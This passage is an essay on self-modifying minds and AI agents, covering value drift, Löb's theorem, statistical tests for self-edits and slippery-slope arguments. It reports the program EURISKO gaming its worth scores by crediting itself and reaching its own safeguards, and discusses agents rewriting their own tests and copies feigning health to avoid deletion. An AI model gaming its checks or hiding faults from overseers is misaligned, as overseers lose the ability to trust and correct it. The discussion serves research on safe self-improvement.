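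An agent can steadily lose ability even if it accepts only edits that raise its test score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly for a timed test, so it scores 0. Each edit makes it fast at one task but unable to do another, so its score rises by one while the number of tasks it can solve falls by one. After five edits, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks.

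This example doesn't contradict the claim that a wrong standard does only constant damage, because the agent also chooses poorly, accepting any edit that raises its score. A perfect chooser using the same test would have made itself quick at all ten tasks and lost nothing. The test is also badly wrong from the start, since an agent that can do everything scores 0 on it. A mistaken standard can therefore lead to gradual decline when the agent accepts any apparent improvement, which is probably how most people would edit themselves.

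The standard may change as well. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes an evaluator whose criteria shift between updates from one that is biased but fixed. Wrong goals in the model of Tětek and colleagues are of the fixed kind. If an AI system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator has already approved, the evaluator's blind spots may get worse with each round. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) represents this with a rough equation in which the match between the evaluator and the true goal decays faster when updates are larger. Fresh human data or a stronger teacher can restore the match. The equation is a guess about how such systems behave, but if it is roughly right, wrong goals can compound too.

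That remedy comes from outside the agent, and Tětek and colleagues did not include outside correction in their model. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent adopt an edit only if the edited version beats the current one in a statistical test on fresh data, with each test stricter than the last. If we accept a 5% chance of ever adopting an edit that brings no improvement, the first test might have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These rates shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests the agent runs. In one set of 2,000 simulated runs of only forty rounds each, agents that used just a brief screening test adopted at least one edit that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the runs.

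This guarantee holds only if the agent cannot rewrite the tests or the system that runs them, and if the tests measure what we care about. The agent that behaves perfectly until step 66 would pass a test that covers only the next ten steps. Because the standard of proof keeps rising, the agent may also need a great deal of evidence to adopt a small but real improvement late in its life.

An edit can also make the agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the edit improves the agent's current performance. A near-optimizer could accept such an edit because the harm would come much later.

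Tětek and colleagues also assumed that the agent's utility doesn't depend on the edits themselves. This is unrealistic for a person, since many edits would feel good immediately. Suppose that the series of edits that leads to ruin at step 67 also gave the agent relief worth 0.02 at step 1. Discounted to step 1, the ruin is a loss of only 0.0096, so even a perfect chooser with γ = 0.9 would deliberately make the edits. The result for perfect agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* relies on the same assumption, so it doesn't apply to this case.

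But an agent's concern about its own edits could also make it more stable. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed giving AI systems goals about how their own goals change. In one version, the system tries to edit itself so that each round of edits multiplies the distance between any two possible versions of it by a fixed factor below 1. A standard theorem then implies that the edits converge on a single end point. With a factor of 0.9, two versions that began one unit apart would be about 0.005 units apart after fifty rounds. Goertzel only sketched his proofs. The system would also still have to achieve such a factor in practice, and even then it could settle into permanent suspicion.

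The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, with a special kind of action for changing itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic. Real agents are part of the world they act on, so they have no clear boundary between doing something and editing themselves. The paranoid man might follow a strict rule about waiting a month before each edit, but still change his own mind by spending every evening on a forum for people who believe their colleagues are plotting against them.

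## Whether an agent can check its own changes

Waiting a month before each edit helps the paranoid man only if he can use that time to find out what the edit will do. He could try the edit on a copy of himself, look for a proof that it is safe, or run enough tests to make a bad result unlikely. With any of these methods, he has to judge what he finds using the mind he is about to change.

### How reliable a check has to be

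Suppose an upload plans 1,000 edits, and each has a 1% chance of being ruinous. He survives only if he catches every ruinous edit before he makes it. With no checks, his chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If his checks catch 99% of the ruinous edits, the risk falls to 0.01% per edit and his chance rises to about 90%.

| Ruinous edits that the checks catch | Chance of surviving 1,000 edits |
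|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

*The risks are invented for illustration. If edits also use up a brain's tolerance, the later ones are riskier than this.*

An edit can also damage the checks. Suppose the 500th of his 1,000 edits leaves him able to catch only half of the ruinous edits that follow. His chance of surviving all 1,000 then falls from 90% to about 8%. That edit might be harmless in every other way, so he could test it carefully and find nothing wrong. Later versions of him can repair the damage only if they still have an accurate record of how the checks were meant to work.

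Software could make far more than 1,000 edits. To have a 90% chance of surviving a billion of them, the upload could miss no more than about one ruinous edit in 95 million. Some people conclude that an upload who relied on ordinary judgement would either go wrong or stop editing early, and that only formal proof could give him enough confidence to continue. Others reply that an intelligent mind would see the danger for itself, make fewer changes and try each one on a copy first. The two sides disagree partly about whether a mind would understand the risks of self-modification before it could modify itself.

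### Trying an edit on a copy

Den Otter planned to test edits on slowed-down copies. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. He also argued that nobody could get from human to superhuman intact without a superhuman mind's help, and that until one existed, anybody who uploaded was "a suicide volunteer". If Yudkowsky was right, the original is a poor judge of its copies, however careful the trial.

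Den Otter presumably wanted the copies slow so that none could outwit the original. But slow copies also take longer to reveal a harmful edit. If an edit drives people mad after three months of experience, a copy running at a hundredth of the original's speed would take 25 years to show it. A copy running a hundred times faster than the original would show it within a day, but if that copy turned against the original, it would have over three months to plan for each day the original had to respond.

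Yudkowsky's question about killing the copies is also a practical one, because a copy that expects the original to delete it if it seems damaged has a reason to seem well. A copy of the paranoid man would be in an especially bad position, since the original really would be watching it and deciding whether to delete it.

Testing an edit on more copies helps to find rare harms. If an edit goes wrong for one copy in a hundred, the upload needs 299 copies for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If it goes wrong for one in a thousand, he needs 2,995. But extra copies don't help with a blind spot that they all share. For example, if an edit made the paranoid man more suspicious, a thousand edited copies of him would all recommend it.

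An edit can also disable the reaction an agent would have used to recognize it as a mistake. Suppose an upload turns down his interest in other people so that he can finish a book. He expects to feel lonely if he has gone too far, and plans to turn it back up if that happens. But his loneliness depended on that interest, so he feels fine and leaves it turned down.

Optimists point out that a gross error would be easy to spot. If an upload tested an edit on a copy of himself, and the copy wanted the opposite of everything he wanted, it would behave so strangely that he would abandon the edit at once. Trouble is more likely when two faults have been cancelling each other out. If the paranoid man has a poor memory, he forgets most of the slights he imagines. Repairing his memory looks safe, but he would then remember every slight. A trial on a copy would probably reveal the effect, if he recognised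 it as harm.

Rollback is more useful if the edited mind doesn't have to ask for it. The upload could arrange for his old self to return automatically after thirty days unless a copy saved before the edit approved of the result. The edit can't have damaged the saved copy's judgement. But if it made the upload much cleverer, the saved copy may be unable to follow his reasons, and the edited upload may be able to talk it into anything. He could avoid a large gap by having each version approve only the next small step. But if one version approved a bad step, the version that judged the next step would already contain it.

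### Proving that an edit is safe

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. A valid proof covers rare and distant cases as well as ordinary ones, so it could catch harms that a trial would miss.

The machine starts with ordinary software for dealing with the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher as well.

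The machine compares each rewrite with leaving its code alone, which keeps it from being greedy. The value of waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small improvement that would block a larger one fails the test if the machine does better by waiting. Schmidhuber's main example of a utility function also adds up the rewards of the machine's whole life without discounting, so ruin at step 67, which a near-optimizer could overlook from step 1, would count in full.

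A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who thought that people couldn't do much with such an improvement either. He seems to have overlooked that people often act on evidence without proof, as doctors do when they adopt a treatment because it worked in trials.

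A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. If the paranoid man wrote his own, he might include his suspicions about his colleagues, and the machine could then validly prove that he would do better with less trust. A sane upload could in principle describe exactly how his mind works, because it runs as code. But he would also have to define staying sane as a formula about the contents of a computer's memory, and nobody knows how to do that.

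### Why the agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

Even with perfect axioms, an agent that demands proof has trouble trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like one tile repeated across a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check every action the successor will take, because the successor will meet situations the agent hasn't foreseen and may be cleverer than the agent. So it needs a general argument. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a logical system, this means proving that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. The agent would like to argue that its successor's actions will be safe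 because the successor acts only on proofs of safety. But this assumes that everything the logic proves is true, and a consistent logic cannot prove that about itself.

The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which holds that if a logic can prove "if this statement is provable in this logic, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. Suppose an agent can prove "if I can prove this edit is safe, then it is safe." Logicians have a standard way to build a sentence S that refers to itself and reads "If I can prove S, then this edit is safe." The argument then runs as follows.

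1. Suppose the agent could prove S. It could also prove that it had proved S, and by putting the two together it could prove that the edit is safe.
2. The agent trusts its own proofs about the edit, so in that case the edit would be safe.
3. The agent has now shown that if it can prove S, the edit is safe. That is what S claims, so it has proved S.
4. Since it really has proved S, it can go through step 1 again and prove that the edit is safe.

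These steps apply to any edit, so an agent that could prove its own proofs reliable for every edit could prove that deleting its entire mind was safe. The theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited time and memory, so being finite doesn't by itself exempt a real computer.

This problem is separate from the existence of safe edits that have no proof. An agent could manage without a few unusual improvements, but Löb's theorem interferes with even the simplest edit, in which the agent replaces itself with something that reasons just as it does. The theorem also affects an agent that never edits itself, because the agent can't prove today that the proofs it will act on tomorrow are sound.

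Designers could get around the theorem by giving each successor a slightly weaker logic, since a strong logic can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But an agent that began with a thousand levels of logic, each able to prove the one below it reliable, would have none left after a thousand successors. Designers could instead write in a rule that permits any successor that demands proofs in the same logic. The agent would follow the rule without being able to show that the successor was safe, and it could never move to a better logic.

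### Trusting later versions too much

An agent that fully trusts its successors could fail in another way. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day, and each day's version will take an action, including waiting, only if it can prove that the button will be pressed. On Monday the agent knows that Tuesday's version will follow this rule, and it trusts that version's proofs. It concludes that the button will be pressed whatever it does today, so it waits. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. The button is never pressed, although every version believed it had proved that it would be.

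This is the procrastination paradox. A deadline removes it, because the last version of the agent before the deadline can't leave the job to a successor. A penalty for each day of delay also helps, provided the agent seeks the best plan rather than just one that will eventually work.

People can make a similar mistake without any formal logic. An upload with a bad temper might put off fixing it because he expects a wiser version of himself to do it better. If every version thinks this way, he keeps the temper forever. A stable flaw usually lasts because the mind endorses it or can't see it, but this one could last even though every version wanted to be rid of it.

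### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent might avoid it by settling for high probability. Logical induction, a method published in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent using this method comes to trust its own future probabilities. If it learns that it will give a statement a probability above 70% next year, it should give the statement at least about 70% today. However, this guarantee covers only beliefs, not goals, and it holds only in the long run. An upload might make his fifty most important edits before it applies.

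*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't want to change that version, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones in this way.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In one form of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then act as the rewired robot would have. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally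 good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This assumption would fail for an upload who feels relief as soon as he makes an edit, because the edit itself would be rewarding.

Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no need to trust its later self, and no powerful agent could do all its thinking at once. In the other form of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, red is the better choice. It can therefore end up with $5 when it could have had $10, which would give it good reason to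 rewrite itself.

To prove that this second kind of agent tiles, they had to assume that such cases don't occur. They admitted that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They also tried more realistic assumptions, including that each edit changes only a single response and can't force further edits. That last assumption excludes edits that change how the agent chooses all its later edits, which are the kind most likely to compound.

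### Tests with an error budget

An upload who can't prove that his edits are safe could still test them statistically, but with a fixed standard of evidence, a useless edit will eventually pass by luck if he tests enough of them. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that he adopts at least one is 64% after 20 tests and over 99% after 100. A stricter standard only delays the mistake. If each has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance is still 63% after 1,000 tests.

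Wu and colleagues avoid this by making each test stricter than the last. If the upload accepts a total risk of δ over his whole life, one way to divide it is to allow test number n an error of

6δ/(π²n²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so these errors add up to at most δ. This limit holds even if the tests tend to go wrong together.

To see how much extra evidence the later tests need, suppose the upload now succeeds at half of the tasks he attempts and adopts an edit only if the edited copy's success rate on a fresh batch of tasks reaches a set threshold. With δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives the number of tasks he needs.

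| Test number | Error allowed | Tasks needed if the mark is 60% | Tasks needed if the mark is 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 175 | about 17,500 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 405 | about 40,500 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 636 | about 63,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003% | 866 | about 86,500 |

The allowed chance of error is a million times smaller on the thousandth test than on the first, but the thousandth test needs only about five times as many tasks. The size of the improvement affects the number of tasks much more. Detecting a gain of one percentage point takes a hundred times as many tasks as detecting a gain of ten. This much caution is practical for an upload who improves himself in large steps, but one who makes thousands of tiny adjustments may spend most of his life taking tests.

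The method depends on counting every test, including those that the edits failed. If the upload rolls back to a version saved before his first test, he forgets the tests he has run and may start again with the generous allowance of 3%. If he does this twenty times, the chance that a useless edit has passed could be as high as 46%. He should therefore keep the count where rollback won't erase it.

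### Eurisko's trouble with its own rules

In the early 1980s, a computer program edited its own reasoning rules and got around its own checks. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, described the program, which searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and circuit design, and for better rules of thumb for finding them. It stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, so one rule could rewrite another. It designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982.

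Each of Eurisko's concepts had a score for its worth, on a scale up to 1,000. One of the first rules Eurisko invented quickly rose to 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

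On another occasion, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule was itself machine-made and was among the first Eurisko deleted, so the deletions stopped. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that some mutant rules did little except trigger themselves again, which trapped the program in an endless loop. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code controlling its overall operation, but its attempts always produced bugs.

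We can't tell from Eurisko whether a program like it would repair itself or break down if left alone, because its programmer, Lenat, supervised it closely. While it was designing its war fleet, he reviewed the results after every twelve hours or so of running, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. Lenat described plenty of damage but no death, though people who discuss self-modifying AI sometimes say that Eurisko gave itself a kind of cancer and died, and that he had to notice and restart it.

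Eurisko caught some of its own mistakes. It once loosened a successful rule by changing an "and" to an "or". The new rule was flagged as relevant much more often but was never more useful. Eurisko detected this, deleted the rule and wrote several others that would have prevented the mistake. It eventually kept two of them. It could do this because it had kept records of how often the rule was flagged as relevant and how often it really was. The cheating rule was harder to deal with because it corrupted the records.

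The size of the pieces also mattered. When each block of code in a rule was about sixty lines long, Eurisko's changes nearly always made things worse. After Lenat divided the rules into pieces of about three lines, each with a known purpose, a high proportion of the changes worked. An upload's brain isn't divided into short pieces with known purposes, so the upload's early edits would probably be more like Eurisko's changes to the long blocks.

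### The part that has to stay fixed

Lenat protected part of Eurisko because he had run out of other ideas, but there may be a general reason to protect part of a self-modifying system. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another. The part that makes the change must stay the same at least until the change is complete.

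Perrier describes the danger in terms of whether the order of two operations matters. Let U be an update to the system and D the operation by which the system tells one thing from another. UD − DU is zero if the system gets the same result in either order, and nonzero if the update changes how the system tells things apart. Perrier proves that this difference carries over to a self-model built from D, unless the terms cancel.

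If the paranoid man sorts his colleagues into friends and enemies before making himself more alert, he counts more friends than if he sorts them afterwards. He also believes he is a fair judge of people, and that belief depends on how he sorts them, so the edit changes what he means by "fair". He therefore has no single standard of fairness for deciding whether the edit was good.

The theorem does not show whether such a change is an improvement. A man cured of paranoia, for example, would sort his colleagues differently too. The theorem also treats the mind as a system of linear operations, which is a large simplification.

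Perrier notes that existing designs keep something fixed. The Gödel machine has a fixed background for proving that a rewrite helps, and self-rewriting AI coding agents have a fixed set of benchmarks. The Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, but only after the old searcher proves that the replacement helps.

Keeping a part fixed only while it makes a change is a weak protection, however. Suppose a mind has two halves. On Monday the left half edits the right, and on Tuesday the edited right half edits the left. Each half stayed fixed while it worked, but by Wednesday both have been edited. To prevent this, some part has to stay fixed permanently, and the mind must be unable to change it, even through a technician or a bug.

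Permanently fixing a judge prevents it from improving as well as from getting worse. If the paranoid man had locked his way of reading evidence on his first day as software, he could never have made the alertness edit that raised his likelihood ratio to 1.4. But the ratio would have stayed at 1.2, and no later version of him, even one wiser in other respects, could have lowered it to 1.

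## Whether approving every step makes the end result acceptable

Suppose the checks work. Every edit does what the upload expects, his mind never breaks down, and he freely agrees to each change before he makes it. He could still become someone he would have refused to become if asked on his first day.

### A hundred small pills

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, but Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, considers a series of weaker pills. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. After he takes the pill, he gets the same offer again.

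Gandhi might plan to stop at five pills because he is sure he would still live by his ideals with 95% of his reluctance to kill. But when he decides whether to take a sixth, he has already been changed by the first five. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming five points less reluctant, this one will want to go down to 90%, and the next to 85%, until Gandhi is killing people.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each Gandhi measures harm from his current values, and judges that a change of n points does 0.1n² million dollars' worth of harm. Whoever takes the next pill then always expects it to do $0.1 million of harm, and he is paid $1 million. The original Gandhi would reach a different total because he would measure the combined change from his own values.

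| Pills taken | Money received | Harm by the original Gandhi's standard | Gain or loss by his standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

*In millions of dollars. The numbers are invented for illustration.*

In this version, Gandhi keeps taking pills because he compares each new pill's effect with the person he has become, not with his original self. Caring slightly less about murder wouldn't be enough to keep him going. Suppose that after five pills he still compares himself with the original Gandhi, but gives the harm only 95% of its old weight. A sixth pill would raise the harm from 2.5 to 3.6, an increase he would count as about $1.05 million, so he would turn it down. An upload who accurately remembers what he was like on his first day, and still cares about the difference, might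 therefore stop without anyone's help.

### Slopes without a bribe

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes a man sliding gradually towards permanent bliss. Feeling better is his incentive, so nobody has to offer him money. The option is always open to him, and he can see and envy other people who are never unhappy. He also has less and less reason to compare himself with his old self, since the comparison no longer troubles him.

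Sotala expected competition to remove human traits too. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in a dish of raw materials, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and kept repeating this. The fastest copiers took over, and after 74 generations a sequence of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. An upload might similarly agree to delete his love of music because rivals without it worked longer hours. His consent would then be weak evidence that he wanted the change. Competition would work against permanent bliss, however, because an upload who did only the minimum needed to survive would lose his place to someone less satisfied.

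A wish to be good can also end badly. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagined seven versions of himself. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself a perfect altruist towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and includes all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living, and decides to value whatever is worthwhile, such as art. Armstrong 6 sees beauty in everything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

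Armstrong claimed only that something like this could happen, but it is hard to say which step the man should have refused. One reader imagined the man asking an AI to rule out such sequences. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. He isn't clever enough to do this, so he asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for a general rule that separates safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

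Other readers blamed the reasoning. The line between living and non-living things may be blurred, but that doesn't make a rock as alive as a dog. Valuing everything worthwhile just means valuing whatever one values. A more intelligent Armstrong should notice these mistakes. The original wish to be "more altruistic" also doesn't specify who deserves concern or why. If he cares about others because they can suffer, his concern will extend only to sentient creatures, not to viruses or rocks. That reason works like the deeper goal that led the AI to change its mind about which side of the road to drive on. But a man whose deepest goal was to end suffering might decide to end all life without making a logical error.

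A single argument could change a mind as much as all seven steps. Some philosophers argue that we have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that we therefore have little reason to think they are correct. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments support drastic changes to human values. They think that an AI system which became misaligned because of such an argument would probably be vulnerable to other alignment failures. An upload who made only small edits could still accept an argument like this in an afternoon, then spend years making small edits to live by it.

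### The comparison with growing up

Ordinary life also changes people's values, and they seldom regret it. Children who learned that they would one day care more about work and less about play might want to prevent the change. Most adults would think the children were mistaken, and would say the same to an upload who was afraid of changing.

The lack of regret is weak evidence, though, because the adult is judging the upbringing that shaped him. The man who edited himself into bliss has no regrets either. A better argument is that growing up often changes people's methods more than their aims. Many adults worry about money only because they want to keep the comforts they had as children, when somebody else paid for them. Growing up also takes about twenty years, happens among people who object to bad behaviour, and follows a course that billions of people have taken before. Someone might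 reasonably trust a wiser version of himself within the normal human range, but not one beyond it.

Some changes of mind are plainly improvements. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from his glass once he learns that it contains poison. Another man wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence lawyer, not the accused. Each man's earlier self would accept the new wish as soon as he learned the fact.

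This suggests testing an edit by telling the unedited mind everything the edited mind knows and seeing whether it comes to want the same things. Gandhi's pills fail this test, because a Gandhi who has taken all hundred needn't know anything about murder that the original doesn't. The man in permanent bliss is harder to judge, because he knows what the bliss feels like, and his original self could learn this only by trying it, which might itself change what he wants.

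### Asking a better-informed self

Philosophers have used a similar idea to define what is good for a person. Norlin (1995) describes these definitions, called full-information accounts, in a review of a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati. They define a person's good as roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the lives open to her. An upload could treat his fully informed self as an adviser on whether a series of edits would be good for him.

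In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel rejected as unworkable a popular view on which a life goes well if it satisfies the preferences the person would have with full information. Murphy (1999) quotes his objection that the limits these accounts remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. A man may love his wife partly because he hasn't lived through ten thousand other marriages. An adviser who remembered them all might be unable to love anyone in that way, and would then be a poor judge of whether the man should stay married.

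Full information might also drive the adviser mad. To compare all the lives open to him, he would need to know what living each one is like, including lives of constant terror and lives devoted to gods that he despised in other lives. A human mind might not be able to hold all of this at once. Somebody could strengthen the adviser's mind first, but that would mean editing it, and the upload wanted an adviser because he wasn't sure which edits to trust.

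Even a sane adviser may have no neutral position to judge from. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) begins with choices such as the one between a religious and a secular life. Whichever we choose, we will come to value some of what that life contains. Two copies of an upload could choose differently, and each could sincerely think he had chosen better. If we settle the matter by asking what the upload prefers, we still have to decide which of his changing preferences should count, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out.

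Rosati also argued that a fully informed self lacks authority over the actual person. In her view, full-information accounts equate a person with their present motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that personal ideals can be part of those motives even when they conflict with the rest. A bad-tempered upload who wishes he were patient could then take advice from a patient version of himself. The paranoid man, however, may admire vigilance, in which case he would choose an adviser even more suspicious than he is.

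In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world in which light bounces around among tiny mirrored machines. The machines probably aren't conscious, and the best Galaxy Joe can do to explain their activity is to call it something like happiness, or abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but Galaxy Joe says this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith can't yet appreciate, or he may have become an alien. Carlsmith was examining the view that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for him, and on that view no independent fact settles which of them is right.

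A more ordinary example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist may call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterward he will call it a revelation. We might distrust any method of persuasion that would work equally well for any conclusion, but that would include growing up in a town, since people become attached to whichever one they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

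The final version's approval is therefore little help. Somebody brainwashed into wanting paperclips could regard the brainwashing as enlightenment, since it taught him to pursue paperclips. "Self-ratification is too cheap," Carlsmith writes. He doesn't think we can simply rely on the present self's preferred method of reflection either, because the present self may be torn between methods or mistaken about them. Someone who has ten copies of himself check each step for a thousand years can still ask why he didn't use a hundred copies, or have somebody check the checkers.

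None of this would matter much if every reasonable method led to the same values. Carlsmith allows that this may happen, but he also thinks a person could end up with different values by reading the same books in another order. Agreement wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. One reader of Armstrong's essay imagined ten trillion sets of starting values leading to only a thousand end points, and took this as a sign of a flawed process. Another had suggested that with few end points, the process would matter more than the starting values. A third saw no problem, because a search for good answers often begins from many more places than it ends in.

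Yudkowsky proposed having an AI look for agreement between people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a very advanced AI that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of them would predictably want the same things, such as not being turned into paperclips, to which nearly everyone might object. Requiring agreement could filter out one man's eventual devotion to rocks, but it would miss a change that most people went through, such as a growing taste for bliss. The imagined people would also be better at controlling or modifying themselves, so their values could drift in the same ways. Armstrong wrote his essay partly to object to extrapolating people's values like this.

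In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky listed some relatively easy ways to wipe out the human species. One was to build a system that modifies itself by a partly random process, such as directed evolution, without keeping a constant target.

### Fixing a limit in advance

Alexander proposes that Gandhi swear an oath to take only five pills. If Gandhi doesn't trust himself to keep it, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. By the original Gandhi's standard, this is better than refusing every pill, which would gain him nothing, and much better than continuing to take pills without a limit.

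Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that takes on special importance as a dividing line. His example is a man who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes always seem worth the lost sleep. But if he regards midnight as the only limit he could keep, he has to choose between stopping now and probably playing all night. He would find it much harder to believe in a new limit of 12:10 chosen at 12:01.

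The oath must still bind Gandhi after he stops agreeing with it. After five pills, he will want to make the same sort of commitment at 90%. In the invented example, five more pills would be worth $2.5 million to him, so his friend must hold possessions that Gandhi values more than that. The pills affect only his reluctance to murder, so he will probably still want his possessions back. An upload, by contrast, could edit itself to care less about property or promises, which would weaken its commitment even if it made those edits for unrelated reasons.

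Gandhi's limit is also easy to state, because his pills change only one quantity. An upload who altered his patience, curiosity and trust in the same year would have to decide how to add these changes together. One of Armstrong's readers suggested letting a person's values move at most two or three steps from where they are now. But if each step equals five pills, three steps take Gandhi to 85%, which the original Gandhi would count as a loss of $7.5 million. The same reader would also let the improved self raise or lower the limit later. That leaves room for growth, but if Gandhi could raise his own limit, each pill would again make him more willing to take the next.

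### Giving the original a veto

Before the first edit, the original could judge an accurate forecast of the final version and refuse to start if he found it objectionable. Armstrong wanted something close to this, with his initial values prevailing in any large conflict. He gave Armstrong 7 no credit for having developed from him, since torture could probably make him accept any values.

A veto would stop Gandhi, Armstrong and the man who becomes permanently blissful. It would also stop real moral progress, because a committed racist would never approve a path that ended with his giving up racism. One reader compared Armstrong's reasoning to that of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women might be next. That man could correctly predict what would follow and still be wrong to object. The original mind also can't assume that a shocking conclusion is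 false. In population ethics, which asks how to value the existence of future people, philosophers have proved that every theory violates at least one highly intuitive requirement.

If the paranoid man had held a veto on his first day as software, he could have prevented the version of himself who was 98% sure of a plot. But he would also have vetoed a cure, because he endorsed his suspicion. The effect of a veto therefore depends heavily on who holds it. We might worry less about whether the holder behaves kindly now than about whether he is an addict, has suffered severe trauma or has spent his life in extreme asceticism.

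A more flexible veto would let the final version argue with the original, who could refuse the change only if he remained unconvinced. Someone who learned that his glass held poison would change his mind about drinking it, and a racist whose views depended on false beliefs might change his mind too if he learned the truth. The Gandhi who had taken a hundred pills would have little to say in his own defence. But a much cleverer successor might persuade the original by manipulating him. Armstrong's readers suggested banning any tactic that the other party would consider unfair if he knew all the facts, or limiting the two to written if-then statements with probabilities attached.

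These rules would also block some honest persuasion. People often lose a prejudice by living among those they feared, and written statements are a poor substitute. In the Feeling Safe trial, for example, most of the patients who had therapy went into situations that frightened them. If the original goes through something similar before he votes, he will be better informed, but he will also have begun to change.

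Carlsmith concluded that people can't forever put off choosing what to value by trying to work out what an ideal self would want. They have to choose, often in the here and now. An upload who wants a fence or a veto has to choose it before he starts editing himself, when he knows least about what the edits will be like.

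## What happened when people could alter their own minds

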